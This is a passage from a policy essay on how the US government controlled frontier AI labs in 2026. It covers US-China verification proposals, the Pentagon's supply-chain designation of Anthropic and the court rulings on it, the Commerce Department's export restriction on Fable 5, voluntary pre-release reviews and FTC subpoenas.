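The stronger argument for state control is that someone has to check that both sides keep the agreement. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, proposes two preparations. The first is a register of where advanced chips are and who owns them. The government could use its existing powers to demand this information at home, and use intelligence agencies to find large data centres abroad. The second is equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep selling their existing models, so they would have less reason to fight the agreement. Marsh thinks the work would need a few thousand vetted installers and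 auditors.

The US government would need the power to enter data centres, alter machines and punish evasion. It would also have to answer for private companies' actions, since China would hardly accept that a lab had cheated without the government's knowledge. This is far more control than the government has now, but most of it would fall on the companies that own data centres, and none of it requires owning a lab. International inspectors already visit privately owned American chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, because a 1998 US law requires companies to let them in.

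A takeover could make checking harder. Military projects tend to be secret, and Chinese officials would trust a lab inside a classified programme less than one that inspectors could visit. Marsh has a related worry about a law that would let Washington pool the country's computers. Such a law would improve America's alternative to a deal and worsen China's, which might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but it might also persuade Washington that it didn't need a deal and Beijing that it was about to lose.

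Goldstein and Salib have a more radical proposal to prevent cheating, in which the two governments would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one and fund it until it was the best in the world. Otherwise, each government would fear that the other was sharing an inferior model and hiding a better one. They would also split the computers that run the merged lab's models roughly equally between the two countries. This would require much more state involvement than an inspection system, and each side would still have to check that the other wasn't running a secret lab. It seems unlikely that either government would agree to this soon.

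### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed on any limit that an inspector could check. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (quoted in Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

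President Trump then drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors.

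On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue on AI to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

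That was less than eight weeks after his refusal, so neither Beijing nor the labs can safely assume that his latest position will last. The military agreement is also vague. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote that the countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but didn't mention limits on military systems. Nobody has published rules or a way to verify compliance. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

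Chinese scholarship on military AI recognises longer-term risks from superintelligence, and the latest five-year plan provides for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, according to The Cairo Review. These concerns may be sincere, and the plan's provision for managing risks at home is some evidence that they are. But the country that is behind gains most from a mutual slowdown, so American officials will probably want to know what inspections Beijing would accept.

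They may soon have a chance to ask, since Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The US government may take longer to settle its position. In October Trump gave a new task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

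## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the US government threatened to force Anthropic, a frontier AI lab, to meet its demands and set a deadline. Anthropic publicly refused. The dispute is the best available test of whether labs should believe such threats. It is also unusually well documented, because Anthropic sued and the emails, memos and social-media posts became evidence.

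### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and kill people without human approval.

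Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude Gov, the military's special version of the model, and could not alter it or switch it off after delivery. The Pentagon seemed comfortable with this arrangement. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon,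 and the Defense Production Act*.

That month American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later gave the appeals court media reports that Claude had been used in the capture. An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the model's use in an operation, and the Pentagon took the question as a warning that the company might interfere in the next one. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

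### The February deadline

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He also said the department had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

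Before the deadline, prediction markets gave a 14% chance that Anthropic would comply, a 23% chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act, and a 16% chance of a supply-chain designation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026). Assuming the government would have imposed either penalty only after a refusal, and wouldn't have imposed both, these odds imply that a refusal had about a 45% chance of leading to one of them.

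Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

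Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close", but they did not reach an agreement.

### What the designation forbids

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which the table compares.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
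|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product's function |
| Effect on Anthropic | No supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | No use of its products in the Pentagon's systems or in contractors' work for it |
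| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Neither law supports the broad boycott that Hegseth announced. Amazon and Google work for the military, so the boycott would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which runs its models on their computers. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for the boycott. Its lawyers also said the first designation would let contractors use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

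The second designation is stricter on contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it doesn't cover the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. A defence contractor can still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, such as designing an airliner.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It needed two cases because companies challenging an exclusion under the 2018 act petition the Washington appeals court directly (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

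On 26 March, Judge Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government abandoned that claim in court and argued instead that it couldn't trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over a contract.

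She also argued that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, but a few days later it was being treated as a potential saboteur.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

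The September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage and malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is also manipulation, even if the motive is good. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail to engage, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

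Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about foreign sabotage, and that the majority had left contractors to choose between obeying the defence secretary and being branded a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

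Katsas said he did not disagree with the California ruling, since the older law requires an adversary and the newer one doesn't. The facts are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits on the military, while Katsas pointed to cases where Claude had refused government users. The best-known case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because it happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But Katsas's worry about future models is reasonable, because Anthropic could train the next one to refuse more requests and the Pentagon's tests might miss the change.

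On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The two sides haven't settled, and the second designation remains in force.

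### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, rather than software suppliers, answer for military decisions. Congress and the courts already decide what the armed forces may do. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander would have to know several companies' ethical policies as well as the law, and might discover in the middle of an operation that a tool was off limits. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it understandably alarmed a defence official. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems, according to the radio station WFMD.

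Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or illegitimate. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that Anthropic understood Claude's failures better than the Pentagon did. He also argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The government can already buy or collect a lot of scattered information about Americans, and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

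Requiring uses to be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the executive branch writes some of the rules. The main restriction on autonomous weapons, for example, is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon could rewrite. But Anthropic's freedom to refuse is less straightforward once the military depends on its product. Mowshowitz reports that Maven, a military targeting system built by the software company Palantir, relied exclusively on Claude. Withdrawing from a system already in use could endanger soldiers, unlike turning down a new contract.

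Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by Mowshowitz, sympathised with the Pentagon's principle but thought the Pentagon should cancel the contract and hire other labs. That seems right. The government's argument is a good reason to stop buying from Anthropic, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons that other companies build, but a poor reason for Hegseth's boycott, which would have stopped an airline that also flies troops from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

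The sides still disagree about how much Anthropic refused. Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development, and the California court found that the company had refused only two uses.

### Why the government carried out one threat and not the other

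The government carried out its threat of a designation, which markets had given lower odds, and did not use the Defense Production Act. One outcome can't show that odds of 16% were wrong, but the designation was the easier threat to carry out for several reasons.

Compelling Anthropic would have been legally risky, and Ball expected judges to respond by narrowing the act. The government would then have lost a power it also uses on ordinary defence suppliers. A designation, by contrast, required only some paperwork and Hegseth's signature.

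The Pentagon could also use other suppliers, as Hegseth said at the February meeting. This made the threat of compulsion less believable, since the Pentagon had little reason to fight for control of a supplier it could replace. An order would also have left the armed forces depending on a company that their leaders said they didn't trust.

The designation did not improve the Pentagon's access to Claude. Its main value was as a warning to other labs (R in the earlier discussion of threats). Lin similarly found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. It is unclear whether the warning worked, because some of Anthropic's competitors were ready to accept the Pentagon's terms anyway.

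Anthropic had strong reasons to refuse, even at a 45% risk of punishment. Mowshowitz argued that the company had built its reputation and recruitment on these commitments, and might have lost a large part of its staff if it gave in. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. A lab with less committed employees, or one more dependent on government money, might well have conceded.

This is only one case, and it didn't involve a threat to seize the company or its weights. Claude was also replaceable, at least over several months. If only one lab had a model that could stop an attack on the power grid, the government would have much more reason to use force. Successful threats are also less visible than cases like this one, because a lab that gives in privately doesn't file a lawsuit. The public record therefore probably makes threats look less effective than they are.

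### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told the California court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue in 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked it what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

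The company's later success suggests that it could bear these losses. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest public share sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This doesn't show that a company could survive the boycott as Hegseth announced it, because Lin had blocked the most damaging measures within a month. The designation also still generates bad publicity. On 20 November, Anthropic's second day as a listed company, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares were trading at around $88 that morning, down from $97 the previous evening, but they had been falling since the first hours of trading, so his remark doesn't explain much of the decline.

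The dispute also hurt the government, because the Pentagon eventually lost a model it admired in order to avoid two restrictions on things it said it had no plans to do. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude, and trade associations described contractors rebuilding products to remove it. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which suggests the models were hard to replace quickly. By November, Michael said the department no longer used Claude for war activities.

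But the government did win a ruling in September that upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the next lab to refuse the government will know that this penalty survived a legal challenge.

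### China's small part in the argument

Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the measures. They said a private company was trying to dictate to the commander-in-chief. Michael's memo, as Lin describes it, was about trust, contract terms and hidden flaws in software. The Washington court cited an urgent military need, but it was referring to the war with Iran. Officials may still have had China in mind, since competition with China is a large part of why the Pentagon wants advanced AI, but they didn't use it to justify punishing Anthropic.

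Most of the people who did bring up China supported Anthropic. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI such as Mythos while the country competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The government's reaction to Mythos supports their argument. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. Ten days later Amodei was at the White House discussing how the company and the government could work together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". Officials became more cooperative, not more threatening, when Anthropic had something the government urgently wanted. Mythos raised N, the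 value of leaving the lab in private hands in the earlier formula, because Anthropic was willing to share the model.

### OpenAI's agreement and the talk of nationalisation

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI accepted it too, but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on existing laws and policies named in the contract, and on keeping technical control by running its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared engineers involved. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans a few days later.

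Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that these protections were "safety theater". His criticism of the contract was reasonable, since a promise to follow the law adds little if the law itself is inadequate. The technical controls could matter more, because the Pentagon could ignore a contract clause more easily than a model's refusal. But the September ruling creates a legal problem for these controls. If training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, OpenAI's safety systems might count too. OpenAI may be safe from a designation mainly because the Pentagon is happy with it.

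Other executives thought the dispute made nationalisation more likely. Alex Karp of Palantir warned that the industry would be nationalised if it rejected the military. He had a stake in the matter, because his company sells to the armed forces and used Claude in its own products. So far his prediction hasn't come true. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and was selling shares to the public nine months later. But Karp was talking about what voters would tolerate after widespread job losses, and that hasn't been tested yet.

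Sam Altman was more relaxed about state control. Answering questions on X the day after the announcement, he said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build human-level AI, though he didn't expect that to happen on the current path. If he meant this, the threat of a takeover would put less pressure on him than on Amodei. He also opposed the designation of Anthropic.

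## Control without takeover: release reviews, export controls and investigations

In 2026 the US government set up a system for reviewing models before release, caused one company to withdraw its best model for almost three weeks, and subpoenaed two labs, but it seized nothing from a frontier lab. Cheng and Katzke had described most of these tools in their 2024 essay on soft nationalisation, so 2026 is a fair test of their theory.

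### The soft nationalisation thesis

Cheng and Katzke expect officials to choose a combination of measures just strong enough to meet their security aims, and to strengthen it as their worries grow. The government would nationalise a company only if no such combination worked.

They illustrate this with three invented scenarios. In early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers, and the government responds with travel restrictions and permanent liaison officers in the labs. In 2029, after news of Chinese drone swarms, the government demands security clearances and seats on the labs' boards. It buys a whole company only in the 2035 scenario, where a biotech start-up's AI has made biological weapons much easier to design.

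Much of this fits what happened. Cheng and Katzke's list of measures includes early access to models and government approval of customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give government testers early access, and the White House began to control who could use Anthropic's Mythos model after the model alarmed officials in April 2026. The government also moved faster than in the scenarios. It first required a licence for a model in June 2026, before even the mildest scenario begins.

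The escalation was much less orderly than the theory suggests. The harsh supply-chain designation came months before the milder voluntary reviews. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to avoid holding back American research, but the June licence requirement at first covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers. The measures fell harder on Anthropic than on competitors with similar models, which security needs alone don't explain.

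Their claim that seizure is a last resort is still untested, because someone who thought a seizure would never make sense would also have predicted none in 2026. It would count against the theory if the government seized a lab without first trying milder measures, or if it loosened its control while growing more worried, as it briefly seemed to be doing in May 2026.

### From 90 days to 30

President Trump signed the order on reviews, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to cover, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The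 public launch comes after the release to these partners.

The government sees the model early and gets some influence over who receives it next. The lab may lose a month and has to trust officials with its secrets, although the order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. The order needs little legal authority because companies take part voluntarily, and section 3(c) rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

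The version that Trump abandoned on 21 May was almost the same, including the disclaimer, but allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), while Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it.

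Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the AI executive order because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". There may have been other reasons. Several chief executives couldn't attend the signing, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

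The worry about delay was reasonable but probably exaggerated. A lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, so a review needn't shorten the American lead in unreleased models. If every lab had waited the full 90 days, the lead in released models might have shrunk by up to three months, which is about the lowest current estimate of the whole lead. But Chinese labs can't copy a model before they can use it, so the wait would have slowed them too. A backlog of models awaiting review might have been a bigger problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which labs released six models, and doubt the government has enough staff to review so many.

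David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein replied on 26 May that without a settled procedure, officials would intervene privately and then overreach in a crisis. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on 12 June.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected institutions. Officials then learned of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

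On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

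On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said it could have given someone a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Fable came back with tighter safeguards, which might mean there was something to fix, or only that both sides wanted a dignified way to end the dispute.

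The legal basis was plausible but untested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control technology as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had sent such letters about advanced chips, but never about access to a model.

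Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the government's case depends on what it was controlling. Model weights are the easiest to count as technology, but customers never receive them. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count. The weakest claim is that using a model over the internet is an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export-control law to remote access, which suggests that the law doesn't already clearly cover it.

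A lab might still struggle to get such an order overturned. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company would mainly have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

The rule about foreigners inside the United States gives the government power over research as well as sales. Officials could stop many of a lab's employees from working on its best model by controlling the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the restriction might have kept away some of the people needed to fix the flaw. If it had lasted, it would also have made it harder to recruit foreign talent.

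The government got more than it had asked for in the 2 June order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give officials early access to new models and to provide staff to help test them. Anthropic also offered a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

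The restriction was probably not the only reason for these promises. Anthropic had already supported voluntary reviews in May, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. Even so, Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable, then obeyed the letter within hours.

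### Requests, threats and subpoenas

Some of the government's control has no formal legal basis. Before June, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press accounts that Kahn cites. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials later asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners. In August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). A lab that agrees to such a request loses sales, and because it agreed, a court is unlikely to examine whether the government could have forced it to comply.

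In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, made the threat behind such requests explicit. He vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department, not Michael, has the power to impose licence requirements. But he sits on the president's AI task force, and after June labs had to take his threat seriously.

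His vow also created a legal weakness. The official reason for the June letter was the danger of foreigners using the models. If the department restricted a lab after a dispute over military contracts, the lab could quote Michael as evidence that the real purpose was punishment. Anthropic won its California case over the supply-chain designation partly on the ground that officials had retaliated against it.

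The Federal Trade Commission's investigation has a firmer legal basis. The commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

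The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could, for example, act against a lab that had misled customers about safety. Its settlements often bind a company for 20 years. In 2021 it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete algorithms trained on users' pictures. An investigation could therefore end with the commission supervising how a lab trains its models, even if nobody cited national security. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

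There is no public evidence that the commission is trying to win concessions for the Pentagon. It also subpoenaed OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Labs may still worry about a connection, because Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025.

| Measure | What the state obtains | What the lab loses | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | An early look, and a say in who gets the model next | Up to 30 days | The lab's consent, under an executive order |
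| Informal request | A delay or a narrower release | Sales | The lab's consent |
| Export licence requirement | A veto over foreign customers and foreign staff | In June, all use of Fable 5 for 19 days | The 2018 export-control act, doubtful for remote access |
| Threat of export controls | Cooperation, if the lab believes the threat | Some freedom to refuse | The same act, but weaker if the aim is punishment |
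| Trade commission subpoenas | Documents and testimony | Legal costs and managers' time | Consumer protection law |

### China on both sides

Competition with China was a reason both for and against these measures. According to Tech Policy Press, the case for controlling who uses American models rested partly on a suspicion that Chinese groups could use them to attack American infrastructure. Opponents of the May order argued that waiting for officials would help Chinese labs catch up. Sacks helped stop a voluntary review because it might slow American companies, and within a month he defended an order that took an American model off the market.

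He wasn't necessarily being inconsistent, since someone can want to keep American models away from China and also want American labs to move fast. But the Fable restriction put these aims in conflict, because Anthropic couldn't exclude foreigners without also excluding Americans.

Between 21 May and 30 June, the government dropped the 90-day review, adopted a 30-day one, imposed a much harsher restriction, then withdrew it. Rozenshtein thought at the time that officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Competition with China seems to have kept the government's interventions short, though it didn't prevent them. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four decisions, all made under a president who often changes his mind.

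### Why smaller threats are more believable

If the government seized a lab, it would risk losing everything it already gets from the lab as a private company (N in the earlier formula). A short restriction keeps nearly all of that. If the government loses 2 units of value from a restriction through delay and reduced trust, the restriction is justified whenever the resulting concessions, including those from other labs, are worth more than 2 units.

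A smaller but more likely penalty can also put more pressure on a lab. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing 200 in a takeover gave the lab an expected loss of 10. If the lab thinks there is a 60% chance of a restriction that would make it lose only 20, its expected loss is 12. It would therefore accept terms under which it lost 11 to avoid the restriction, but not to avoid the takeover. The numbers are invented, but since June, labs have had good reason to think that export restrictions are far more likely than seizure.

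Having a penalty that is easier to impose also makes the threat of seizure less credible. Suppose that restrictions bring the government a net gain of 5, so that leaving the lab in private hands is worth 25 instead of 20. A smooth seizure with a 45% chance of surviving in court is worth 24.5. The government would therefore have reason to seize the lab if it couldn't impose restrictions, but not if it could.

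Export controls can replace a takeover when the government wants to delay a release or choose the customers. They can't directly make a lab retrain a model or permit autonomous weapons. The government can only use them to penalize a lab for refusing, and in February Anthropic accepted a serious penalty rather than give way on its two limits. If a lab keeps refusing something the government considers vital, the government could cite the failure of milder measures as a reason to take the weights.

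### Customers who can leave

The June restriction was technically easy to reverse, but its effect on trust may last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the restriction to American control of GPS, the satellite navigation system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, so China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo because even American allies couldn't fully trust American promises.

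European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that focuses on Europe. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, restrictions on American models may mostly affect which country's models foreigners use.

So far the damage looks limited. Anthropic's record share sale came less than five months after Fable's return. The Chinese alternatives were also weaker at the work that most worried officials. In July British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 difficult software flaws. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. But the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found the gap smaller. Woodward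 and Rogoyski add that relying on China is risky too, since Beijing could restrict its labs' future models. Those reservations may not matter much to a European bank that needs reliable software more than the strongest hacking ability.

The restriction also looked arbitrary. The government had published no criteria for it, and reportedly didn't plan to treat other models with similar abilities the same way. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision or been required to (S&P Global, 2026). He called the restriction a step towards objective standards for the whole industry, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials weren't only pursuing Anthropic. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction as proof that he had been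 right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it look like part of the same quarrel.

Unpredictability might frighten labs into conceding more, but only if they think cooperation will protect them. A lab that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to give up anything important. Published rules would reassure labs and foreign customers, but would make it harder for officials to use export controls as punishment.

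Each restriction may also weaken the next threat. If foreign customers switch to Chinese or European models, the lab has fewer foreign sales to lose, so another restriction is less likely to change its decision. Officials would still have power over the lab's foreign employees, but using it would slow the research that keeps the United States ahead.

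## Public ownership stakes in AI companies

Shares in AI labs can give the government part of the labs' profits without power over them, whereas the restrictions of 2026 gave it power but no share of the profits. By July 2026 the Trump administration had made 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth nearly $27 billion, according to a count by the Council on Foreign Relations that Wilkins reports in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*.

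### What a share carries

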